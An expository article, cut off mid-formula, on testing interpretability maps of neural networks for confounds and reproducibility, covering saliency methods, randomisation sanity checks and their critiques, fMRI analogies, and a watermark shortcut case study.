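# Testing Interpretability Maps of Neural Networks for Confounds and Reproducibility

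## What interpretability maps show and how they can mislead

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs are good enough, and nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. Interpretability research tries to recover some of those rules by finding which parts of an input the output depends on, what the network represents internally, and which components produce its outputs. The result is usually an interpretability map, which is any output of an interpretability method that assigns importance or meaning to parts of an input or of a network. Examples include a heat map over a photograph, a direction among the network's internal values, a dictionary of labelled features, and a wiring diagram for one behaviour.

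Two networks can give the same answers on every test but compute them differently, one by a robust rule and the other by a shortcut that fails outside the test set. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives this as one of the main reasons for looking inside networks. But an interpretability map only helps if it depends on the network in the right way, and that is hard to check. Most methods return a map for any network and any input, even when there is nothing to find.

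### The kinds of map

An attribution map (or saliency map) scores each part of an input by its importance for one output. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, define the task as taking a network and an input with $d$ features and returning $d$ scores. For a photograph the features are pixels, and the scores make a heat map. Write $f_c(x)$ for the network's score for class $c$, say "dog", on the image $x$. Five common methods then differ as follows:

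- **Gradient:** $a_i = \partial f_c(x)/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the dog score changes when pixel $i$ changes very slightly.
- **Gradient times input:** $a_i = x_i \cdot \partial f_c(x)/\partial x_i$, the same rate multiplied by the pixel's value.
- **Integrated gradients:** $a_i = (x_i - \hat{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c(\hat{x} + t(x-\hat{x}))}{\partial x_i}\,dt$, which accumulates the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $\hat{x}$ (often a black image) to the real one.
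- **Layer-wise relevance propagation:** start from the output score and redistribute it backwards, layer by layer, by fixed rules, until every pixel has a share. One version of it equals gradient times input up to a scaling factor, if one ignores numerical stability.
- **Grad-CAM:** $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \omega_k A_k)$, where $A_k$ is the $k$-th grid of responses in the last convolutional layer, $\omega_k$ is the average gradient of the dog score with respect to that grid, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse heat map that software stretches over the image.

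These methods can disagree even when the function is fully known. For $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(2,3)$, the output is 6. The gradient gives scores of $(3,2)$, which rank the first feature higher, while gradient times input gives $(6,6)$, a tie. Integrated gradients gives $(3,3)$ from the baseline $(0,0)$, but $(6,0)$ from the baseline $(0,3)$, which attributes the whole output to the first feature. Each score is correct by its own method's definition, but there is no agreed definition of "importance", a notion that Wang and colleagues say lacks rigorous mathematical support. Researchers usually respond by proposing axioms that a good method should satisfy. Completeness, for instance, requires the scores to add up to the output, or to the difference between the output and the output at the baseline. Both integrated-gradients results satisfy this axiom, even though they differ.

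The other kinds of map describe the inside of the network. An activation is the value an internal unit takes while the network processes an input, and an activation map shows where, or on which inputs, a unit responds. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose activation is large whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. Before labelling it a "blue" neuron, they would also check that changing its value shifts the output towards or away from blue-related things. Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, so it is risky to label a neuron from the few inputs that activate it most.

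A probe is a simple classifier, often logistic regression, trained to read a property from a network's activations. Given an activation vector $h$, it computes the probability of, say, "this word is a noun" as $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The learned vector $w$ is a direction in activation space, often called "the noun direction". High accuracy shows that the information is available in the activations, but it doesn't show whether the network uses it.

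Unlike probes, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need labels in advance. It is a small second network that approximates an activation vector $h$ as a sum, $h \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$, in which nearly all the coefficients $z_j$ are zero for any one input. The directions $d_j$ are its features, often many thousands of them. If one feature is active almost only on words inside legal citations, the analyst or another language model labels it "legal citation".

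Finally, a circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that supposedly produces a given behaviour. In a much-studied example, GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, continues "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The proposed circuit is a set of attention heads (components that move information between words) that together find the name that occurs only once. Researchers test a circuit by switching off everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour persists.

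### Plausible, repeatable, faithful

Wang and colleagues recount a well-known case in which an image classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A heat map that highlights the snow is correct for this network, even though it looks wrong to anyone who expects ears and muzzles to be highlighted. A map that highlights the muzzle would look plausible but be false. A map's plausibility to people is therefore separate from its faithfulness, which is whether it matches what the network computes.

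People can judge a heat map's plausibility by looking at it, but testing its faithfulness takes an experiment. The obvious one is to delete the pixels that the map marks as important and see whether the network's score falls. But a photograph with a grey hole in it is unlike anything in the network's training data, and Wang and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether the score fell because the deletion removed important content or because it damaged the input.

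Repeatability is how well maps agree when someone repeats the measurement under the same conditions. Retraining the same architecture with a new seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training or analysis) counts as the same conditions. Reproducibility is how well maps agree when a condition changes, such as the architecture, the dataset or the analyst's choices. Both are comparatively easy to measure because they only require comparing maps with each other, which makes it tempting to rely on them.

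A measurement can be repeatable and reproducible but still wrong. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives the same reading a hundred times in a row, and another person in another room gets that reading too. In a living room it even looks plausible, and on some days it is correct. The fault only shows when somebody changes what the reading should depend on, for example by putting the thermometer in ice water. A saliency method that always highlighted the middle of the picture would have a similar fault. Its maps would be consistent across seeds and architectures, and they would usually look sensible because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle.

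If two retrained copies of a network produce different maps, the method may be unstable, or the copies may have learned different solutions, in which case both maps could be faithful.

Four more terms help describe what goes wrong with the thermometer and in less obvious cases. The target is the property or mechanism that a map is meant to show. The proxy signal is the quantity that the method measures and that people treat as a stand-in for the target, such as the size of a gradient for importance or the accuracy of a probe for what a network represents. A confound is a variable that is correlated with the target in the data, so that a map can track it instead. If the positive film reviews in a collection are longer than the negative ones, a "sentiment" probe may be detecting length, and testing it on more reviews from the same collection won't reveal the problem. A null model is a network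 or dataset built to lack the claimed mechanism. Running the same method on it provides a comparison, as the ice water does for the thermometer.

### Two warnings from brain imaging

Neuroscience had a similar problem earlier. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, a proxy for neural activity, in many thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. The standard analysis tests each voxel separately for a response to the task.

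Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, scanned a dead salmon with fMRI while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to determine what emotion each person was feeling. Of the 8,064 voxels in the search volume, 16 were significant at a threshold of 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity.

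The error comes from the number of tests. At a threshold of 0.001, a voxel containing only noise passes one time in a thousand. That is strict for a single test, but 10,000 independent tests yield about ten false positives on average, and the chance of getting none is roughly 1 in 22,000. By the same arithmetic, the salmon should have produced about eight. It produced sixteen, which is less surprising than it looks because neighbouring voxels rise and fall together, so false positives occur in clumps. Because of this clumping, the popular informal safeguard of ignoring isolated voxels and reporting only clusters can also fail. The salmon analysis required at least three voxels together, and the cluster passed.

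Corrections for multiple comparisons make the significance threshold stricter to account for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by that number, so 10,000 tests at an overall error rate of 5% need an individual threshold of 0.000005. Bennett and colleagues used two less conservative corrections, and no salmon voxel was significant under either one, even when they relaxed the error rate to 25%. Software for these corrections was already standard. According to the journal version of their study, 193 of 260 relevant fMRI articles in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used a correction, compared with 9 of 42 presentations at one conference poster session.

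The salmon study was therefore an argument for using a known statistical correction, not evidence that fMRI fails. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) complain in *Go Figure* that people have misquoted it as evidence against fMRI ever since. They partly blame the study's only figure, which shows the active voxels before correction, while only the text reports that none remained afterward.

Results can also depend on the analyst. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) had 70 independent teams test the same nine hypotheses on the same scans. The scans, described in *fMRI data of mixed gambles*, came from 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. No two teams chose the same workflow. A later commentary, *The Failure of Blobology*, lists the share of teams that answered yes to each hypothesis.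 The teams mostly agreed on some hypotheses (84% yes on one, about 6% on others), but on five of the nine the share was between 22% and 37%. A reader who had seen only one team's paper on one of those five would have had a fair chance of getting the minority answer.

This result has a qualification that people often leave out. Taylor and colleagues went back to the teams' brain maps and found that most had similar spatial patterns and differed mainly in the strength of the statistics. Much of the disagreement appeared when each team cut its map off at a threshold and turned a graded picture into a yes or a no. A region just above the line in one analysis and just below it in another counts as a contradiction, although the underlying numbers are nearly the same. This matters for neural networks too, because heat maps that show only the top few per cent of pixels, and circuits that keep only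 the connections above some score, go through the same kind of cut. Before concluding that two maps conflict, one should compare them uncut. (The comparison can go either way. One of the near-empty maps that Taylor and colleagues examined turned out to have almost nothing below the threshold either.)

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper by Méloux and colleagues, argues that "fragility" has become a catch-all for problems that have different causes and need different remedies. It distinguishes four such problems.

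Their scheme treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network. One picks a collection of questions $q$ about the network $f$, with weights $\mu$ for how much each matters; a set $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible explanations; and a measure $D$ of how wrong an answer is. The quality of an explanation $e$ is then its average error,

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(q(f),\, S_e(q))\big],$$

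where $q(f)$ is the true answer and $S_e(q)$ is the answer one would derive from $e$. For a probe, the questions ask which label goes with a given activation, $\mathcal{E}$ contains the linear classifiers, and $D$ counts mistakes. For a circuit, $\mathcal{E}$ contains the possible subnetworks, and the questions ask what the output looks like with everything else switched off.

**Estimation error** means that the method has not found the best explanation in $\mathcal{E}$, because it used limited data, one seed or one setting, or because the analyst ran many tests without correcting for them. The dead salmon is an example. Méloux and colleagues built a counterpart using BERT, a language model, with all its weights random. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, summarised the activations of each layer by their main directions of variation, and tested every direction in every layer for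 a correlation with positive or negative sentiment at a threshold of 0.05. Some directions passed, even though the network had never been trained. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they don't expect the correlations to survive such a correction.

**Misspecification** means that even the best explanation in $\mathcal{E}$ fits badly. Suppose a network marks a property by making exactly one of two units active, so that $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ mean yes while $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ mean no. No straight line separates the yes cases from the no cases, and if all four are equally common, the best linear probe on the two units still gets a quarter of them wrong. The probe scores low because it is linear, even though the network has the information.

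**Non-identifiability** means that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. Attribution is prone to this because completeness supplies only one equation for $d$ unknown scores, and infinitely many maps satisfy it. Méloux and colleagues also cite Dombrowski and others, who built inputs that change the attribution map arbitrarily while leaving the network's output the same. In circuits, the same ambiguity arises when a network contains several pathways that could each produce the behaviour on their own.

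In a **mismatch between measurement and claim**, the method may have measured one thing well, but the claim is about another. In the paper's example, a probe can read a concept from the activations, and somebody reports this as evidence that the network computes the concept. Most problems with proxy signals and confounds are of this kind, including the review-length probe.

The scheme is useful in practice because it shows how little collecting more data helps. Additional examples and seeds reduce estimation error but leave the other three problems almost unchanged, so an experimenter can end up with a very precise answer to the wrong question.

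Méloux and colleagues go further and call non-identifiability the common root of the field's failures. That seems too strong. If a saliency method draws much the same heat map after someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers, the simplest diagnosis is that the map depends mostly on the picture, which is a mismatch rather than non-identifiability. Méloux and colleagues also discuss a simpler rival view, that these failures are faults of particular methods and better methods will fix them. They reply that many of the fixes so far, such as limits on probe complexity or comparison with random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies that people introduced one case at a time. This is fair, but it doesn't show that a general framework would have produced them any sooner.

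### How far the comparison with brains goes

Interpretability closely resembles fMRI in some respects. An analyst who searches a language model's many layers, units and directions for a match to some concept is running a great many tests. In both fields, the analyst's choices shape the result, and researchers infer a function from a signal that merely accompanies it. Neuroscientists have long warned that activity in a brain region does not identify a mental process, because the same region takes part in many.

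Experimenters can do things to a neural network that nobody can do to a brain. They can copy it exactly, run the copy on the same input a thousand times, switch off any component and restore it afterwards, or train the network again from a different seed. They can also keep the architecture and randomise the weights in some or all layers, which gives a null model that differs from the original only in what it has learned. These comparisons often take little compute. According to Méloux and colleagues, several useful null models need no retraining and take a single pass through the network or less. Omitting the comparison is therefore harder to justify in an interpretability study than in an fMRI study.

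The salmon's brain had no access to the photographs, so anything the scan found there was noise, and a stricter threshold removed it. A network with random weights, by contrast, still receives the input, so its activations differ from sentence to sentence and carry a scrambled version of the information in the words. A probe on such a network can therefore succeed well above chance. No correction for multiple comparisons will remove this result, because the activations do contain the information, even though it came from the sentence and the network did nothing to produce it.

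## Testing saliency maps on networks with random weights

A network with random weights is also a natural null model for attribution maps. If a heat map is meant to show what the network learned to rely on, replacing the learned weights with random ones should change it substantially. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this comparison into a practical test, on which later versions are based. Until then, researchers had mostly judged saliency methods by how sensible the maps looked. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) notes that the inventors of SmoothGrad, a popular method, openly said they had no ground truth, so they followed earlier work and compared maps by eye.

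Adebayo and colleagues tested the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, along with three methods known for clean-looking maps:

- **Guided Backpropagation** computes the gradient, but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back from the output to the image.
- **Guided Grad-CAM** multiplies the coarse Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map, pixel by pixel.
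- **SmoothGrad** adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

The weight test comes in two versions. In cascading randomisation, the researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers one block at a time, starting at the output end and keeping each block randomised, until no learned weights remained. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. After each step they recomputed the map for the same image and compared it with the original map. In the layer-by-layer version, they randomised a single layer and left the others trained, to find out which layers a map depends on. They also ran the tests on small networks they had trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

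For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 8, and trained a network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Since the labels had nothing to do with the pictures, the network could only memorise them, and it did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network on the same test images. They give the example of a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its map for a scan is the same as that of a network trained on the correct diagnoses, the map does not explain how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

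They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways:

- **Spearman correlation of the signed scores.** Rank all the pixels in each map from most negative to most positive and correlate the ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.
- **Spearman correlation of the absolute scores.** Drop the signs before ranking, so that strong evidence for a class and strong evidence against it count alike.
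- **Structural similarity (SSIM).** Compare the maps window by window on their average, their variance and how they vary together.
- **Histograms of gradients (HOG).** Record the directions of the local edges in each map and correlate the two records.

To check the measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 images against random noise. All four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

### Which maps changed

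The gradient map changed when the weights were randomized, and the researchers judged that Grad-CAM did too. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change on any architecture or dataset, no matter how much of the network was random. For example, in a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation map was nearly indistinguishable from the map for the same network with completely random weights. In the label test, the Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but they still marked most of the digit as evidence for the class and would have looked plausible to a casual viewer.

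Grad-CAM passed less clearly than summaries of the study suggest. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores stayed high, like those of the two methods that failed, so an analyst who had used only SSIM would have failed Grad-CAM too.

After the researchers randomised several blocks of Inception v3, a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input. The maps also still resembled the originals by absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. In the label test, the shape of the digit also stayed visible, but many of the signs changed.

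The reason is that both methods multiply by the input. Suppose a bright pixel has the value 0.9 and a dark one 0.1, and the gradients are as follows:

| | Trained network | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (bright, dark) | (1, −3) | (−2, 1) |
| Gradient times input (bright, dark) | (0.9, −0.3) | (−1.8, 0.1) |

The dark pixel has the larger absolute gradient in the trained network, and the bright pixel has the larger one in the random network. After multiplication by the input, the bright pixel has the larger absolute score in both. The signs still differ, so the signed order reverses between the networks. If the random gradients are independent draws from the same bell curve centred on zero, the bright pixel has the larger absolute product about 93% of the time, because the dark pixel's gradient must be more than nine times as large to overtake it. With signs included, the bright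 pixel ranks higher 50% of the time. MNIST is an extreme case because its background pixels are exactly zero and get a score of zero from any network. Integrated gradients with a black baseline reduces to the same product when the network is linear. Adebayo and colleagues also multiplied whole images by random vectors in place of gradients and found that the structure of the input dominated the product.

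So whether integrated gradients passes depends partly on how the map is drawn. A heat map of absolute values discards the signs, which were the part that changed with the weights. According to a later critique by Binder and others, Sundararajan and Taly raised this objection in 2018 and showed that the method passes the cascading test when the signs are kept.

### The comparison with an edge detector

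An edge detector marks abrupt changes in an image's brightness without any training or neural network. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs. They found that the maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants resembled it most, and that these methods also responded least to randomisation. When they blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges, the maps from these methods looked much the same.

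They worked out how edges can get into a map by analysing a tiny network that slides one $3\times3$ filter $w$ over the image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl},$$

where $a$ is 1 if the unit at that position is active and 0 if it isn't. The gradient therefore depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. In a uniform patch of sky they are all in the same state, so every pixel gets the same score. At the edge of a wing the pattern changes, and the outline appears in the map. This happens with random filters too. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that something similar happens in deep networks.

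A saliency map that looks like the output of an edge detector isn't necessarily wrong, because the network may rely on outlines. The evidence against Guided Backpropagation is that its maps stayed the same when the network changed. However, even a random convolutional network responds to some parts of an image more than others. Adebayo and colleagues accept that a map of such a network may show something true about its architecture, which gives critics grounds to question the test.

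### When both networks should give the same map

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit, so trained and random networks both have nothing else to respond to. If the correct map highlights the digit for both networks, similar maps are not evidence against the saliency method. ImageNet photographs often show a single centred object, so they may have the same problem.

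They formalise this with a causal diagram in which the task influences both the trained network and the images used for testing. The task is then a confound, and they remove it by comparing maps within each task and averaging over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t \mid X=x).$$

Here $S(x;M)$ is the map of image $x$ for network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random one. The 2018 experiment is the special case that includes only ordinary classification tasks. ("Confound" may be the wrong word. The experimenter decides whether to use the trained or the random network, and the task doesn't influence that decision. What the task changes is how large a difference one should expect.)

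Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks in which a trained network should rely on parts of the image that a random one would not favour. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the damaged images. On an intact digit, its Guided Backpropagation map clearly differed from the random network's. In another task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, both to 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted the object each network needed for its task. In the final task, Yona and Greenfeld put two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with a label that depended only on the espresso. The maps of a network fine-tuned to about 77% accuracy concentrated on the espresso, while those of an untrained network and a pretrained one without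 the fine-tuning covered both pictures.

These examples refute the general claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores what a network has learned. However, they are mostly images judged by eye, and they cover only this method and the plain gradient. For an ordinary photograph of a bird, the map still looks the same whether or not the network has been trained. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful map must depend on the network, but conclude that, with suitable tasks, methods may pass the test too easily for it to tell them apart. Chaszczewicz similarly concludes that a failure applies to a particular combination of method, network and task.

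### Noise and surviving structure

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) begins with two tests that rank saliency methods differently. The first blurs the image patches that a map scores highest and measures how far the network's confidence falls. A faithful map should make it fall quickly. On three image classifiers, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did substantially better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The second test, which randomizes the network's weights, favoured the gradient-based methods over Guided Backpropagation. According to the 2022 preprint, the blurring experiment used 1,000 ImageNet images, with up to 30 patches blurred in each.

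They trace part of the conflict to the similarity measure. For two windows $A$ and $B$ at the same place in the two maps, SSIM is the product of two fractions. One compares the average scores in the windows, and the other compares their patterns:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c},$$

where $c$ is a small constant. If one map is random noise, the covariance is about zero and this fraction becomes tiny. The test counts low similarity as good, so a method that draws fresh noise every time gets nearly the best possible score. (The calibration from 2018 already contains this result: noise scored close to zero on all four measures.) Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so sharply from pixel to pixel that they behave much like noise, and Binder and colleagues argue that this helps gradient methods pass.

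Their other argument concerns the layers that the cascade hasn't reached. The network can be written as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower part and $g$ is the randomised upper part. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to some pixel, then $f$ can't respond to it either, whatever $g$ is. A faithful map has to give that pixel a score near zero before and after randomisation, which makes the two maps similar. Binder and colleagues kept the trained layers of the classifier VGG-16 up to layer 12 and randomised the rest with five different seeds. The relevance-propagation maps still marked the outline of a fish and the hole on a golf green as relevant, but not the lake or the grass.

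Strongly active units also tend to keep their influence under new random weights. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for the chance that a neuron's weak inputs outweigh its strong ones. The chance is about 3% when there are equal numbers of each and the strong inputs are ten times larger. Randomisation can leave even the output mostly intact in ResNets, whose skip connections carry a copy of the signal past each block. When the researchers randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the originals. The map barely changed, as a faithful map should when the network is still doing nearly the same thing.

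Binder and colleagues conclude from this that the test can show whether randomisation has any effect on a map, but shouldn't be used to rank methods by the size of the effect. The argument is convincing for partly randomised networks, but less so for the bone X-ray example, where no trained layer was left and the map still looked the same. The blurring test isn't a neutral standard either, since they admit that the altered images are partly implausible and that altering them differently would give other results. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, likewise lists the size of the altered regions and what replaces them among the choices that affect such tests.

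### Attempts to repair the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two replacements for the weight test. One, the smooth version, adds noise to 50 copies of the image and averages their maps before comparing the trained and randomised networks, which reduces the advantage a method gets from having noisy maps. With this change, SSIM rose sharply for the gradient-based methods and barely changed for Guided Backpropagation, as Binder and colleagues would predict. But the largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore seems to explain some of the 2018 ranking, but perhaps not most of it, unless a lot of noise remains after averaging 50 copies.

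The efficient version drops pairwise comparison and randomises the whole network at once. It sorts the scores in a map into $B$ bins, takes $p_i$ as the share in bin $i$, and computes the entropy $\xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over the bins. The result is the relative rise in entropy,

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $e$ is the map of the trained network and $\hat e$ the map of the random one. Pure noise has about the same entropy both times, so it scores near zero. This removes the reward for noise, but it relies on the assumption that an untrained network should produce a more disordered map. A linear network shows how that can go wrong. Its gradient map is just its list of weights, so if one shuffles the weights, the map changes completely while its histogram, and therefore its entropy, stays the same. A perfectly faithful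 map would score zero.

Under the efficient test, Guided Backpropagation moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad. No method ranked first on all four combinations of network and dataset, and in some a random map still ranked above one or more real methods. Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the tests by checking whether scores and rankings stayed stable under slight disturbances and changed under severe ones. The original test never had the highest reliability in 16 comparisons, but the margins were often within the measurement error, and no version scored above 0.74 out of a perfect 1. The maps from all ten attribution methods changed at least somewhat under randomisation, so all ten methods, including Guided Backpropagation, passed by the yes-or-no standard.

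### Results on other networks and tasks

Later studies apply the tests to networks other than the original classifiers, and the outcome still depends on the architecture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran them on three networks that draw boxes around objects. Using 15 detections, they judged the randomised maps by eye on features such as texture, artefacts and resemblance to edges, and gave higher scores to maps that changed more. All four methods they tried scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the two versions of Guided Backpropagation scored 1 and the two versions of integrated gradients scored 5. They infer that the detector matters more than the method, which fits the results for EfficientDet-D0 and SSD better than those for Faster R-CNN. One of their explanations is that EfficientDet-D0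 has no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation has no negative values to remove and behaves like the plain gradient.

Skip connections have also required changes to the weight-randomisation test. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) adapts it to a weather-forecasting network that passes the predicted quantity's value from six hours earlier directly to the output. Randomising the layers that this connection bypasses does not change the value it passes.

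The choice of similarity measure can reverse the result. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a medical-image classifier, the network's built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with its counterpart from a fully randomised network. By this measure the map fails the test, but the most important tenth of the image overlapped by only 0.109 between the two maps, where chance is 0.10. Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps without negative values. For example, two unrelated maps whose scores average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, have a cosine of about 0.96. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a milder version of the problem, in which maps are more similar by ordinary correlation than by rank correlation. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' critique. It compares the maps at every stage of the cascade and tabulates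 the similarity that remains once every convolutional and linear layer is random. It still ranks pixels by absolute score, which causes the same problem as in 2018 for methods that multiply by the input.

Binder and colleagues' point about surviving layers changes how one should read some recent results. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested a crop disease classifier on 40 images. When the final classifier layer was randomised, the rank correlation with the original map was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's correlation was 0.81 when the last feature block was randomised as well, and it fell to 0.32 only when the randomisation reached earlier blocks. The study concludes that low-level image structure, independent of what the classifier learned, determines much of the SmoothGrad map. But the map changed when the learned weights in the earlier blocks were randomised, so a better reading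 is that SmoothGrad depended on the early part of the network and very little on the part that chooses the class.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised only the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16, which turn image features into class scores. For a method called SplitLRP, the maps before and after had a rank correlation of about 1.00. Some similarity is expected because the lower layers were left intact, but a map that doesn't change when the last three are randomised can't explain why the network chose "tench" over "golf ball".

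### What follows from passing or failing

If a method fails the weight test on some kind of network and image, it is unsuitable there for any purpose that depends on the weights. A map that is the same for a trained and an untrained network can't help an engineer find out what went wrong in training, or show a doctor that the network learned to rely on the lesion. Failing the label test similarly rules out using the method to support claims about how images relate to their correct labels. These conclusions hold only if the two networks rely on different parts of the image, which is easy to arrange when the image contains an espresso and a baboon but hard to establish when it contains only a white digit.

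Passing the two tests shows much less than failing them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, calls them necessary but not sufficient, and a useless method can easily be built to pass both. For example, a method could seed a random number generator with the network's weights and display the output as a heat map. The map would be identical on every run with the same network and completely different for any other network, but it would contain no information about which pixels matter. Showing that a map is faithful requires independent knowledge of what the network relies on, for instance because the experimenter trained it to use a watermark.

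## Do heat maps reveal that a classifier relies on a watermark?

The best-known case of a heat map exposing a shortcut involves photographs of horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of program that feeds summary statistics of small image patches into a linear model. They recognised horses about equally well, with an average precision of 82% for the network and 80% for the Fisher vector classifier.

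The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to make heat maps for both classifiers, and the maps looked very different. On one photograph, the network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted a copyright watermark in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had similar watermarks, which the benchmark's organisers and users had not noticed.

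The researchers then removed the watermark from a horse picture, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the watermark to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, it classified the picture as a horse. Removing the watermark hardly changed the neural network's answer or heat map.

Many people have concluded from this case that if a map highlights a feature, the model has learned to use it. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) presents the case as an example of how explanations expose "Clever Hans" predictors, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. In *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), researchers trained a different network, VGG-16, on the same benchmark. A deliberately conservative version of the network's map highlighted the watermark, and they took this as confirmation that the network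 relied on it.

The original evidence was stronger than that, because Lapuschkin and colleagues had also edited the pictures. They had a control as well, since the network's map of the same photograph did not highlight the watermark. (The control is imperfect. They used different LRP rules for the two classifiers, which may account for some of the difference.)

### A controlled test with cats and dogs

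A better control would be a set of networks that differ only in whether the watermark was useful during training. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained such networks on 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They overlaid a light, translucent logo on some of the pictures, which gave three versions of the data:

- **Confounded:** 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have the watermark.
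- **Balanced:** half of the dogs and half of the cats have it.
- **No watermark:** none of the pictures have it.

For each version, they randomly split the pictures into training and test sets five times, and trained five small convolutional networks from different initial weights on each split. They tested every network on all three kinds of test data. The table shows the average AUROC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen dog a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat.

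| Training data | Confounded test | Balanced test | No-watermark test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks performed best when the watermark predicted the class and much worse when it didn't. Their performance dropped less on pictures without a watermark, probably because its absence shifts every score in the same direction and mostly preserves the ranking. The balanced networks performed about equally well in all these conditions. Only the confounded networks had learned the shortcut, so a map that reveals shortcuts should distinguish them from the others.

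To find out whether it does, Clark and colleagues made two copies of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and computed maps with five methods. They used integrated gradients, two versions of LRP (LRP-ε and LRP-αβ), Gradient SHAP (a relative of integrated gradients that samples points at random) and Deconvolution (a forerunner of Guided Backpropagation). They summarised each map by the relative importance of the watermarked area,

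$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W} a_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} a_i},$$

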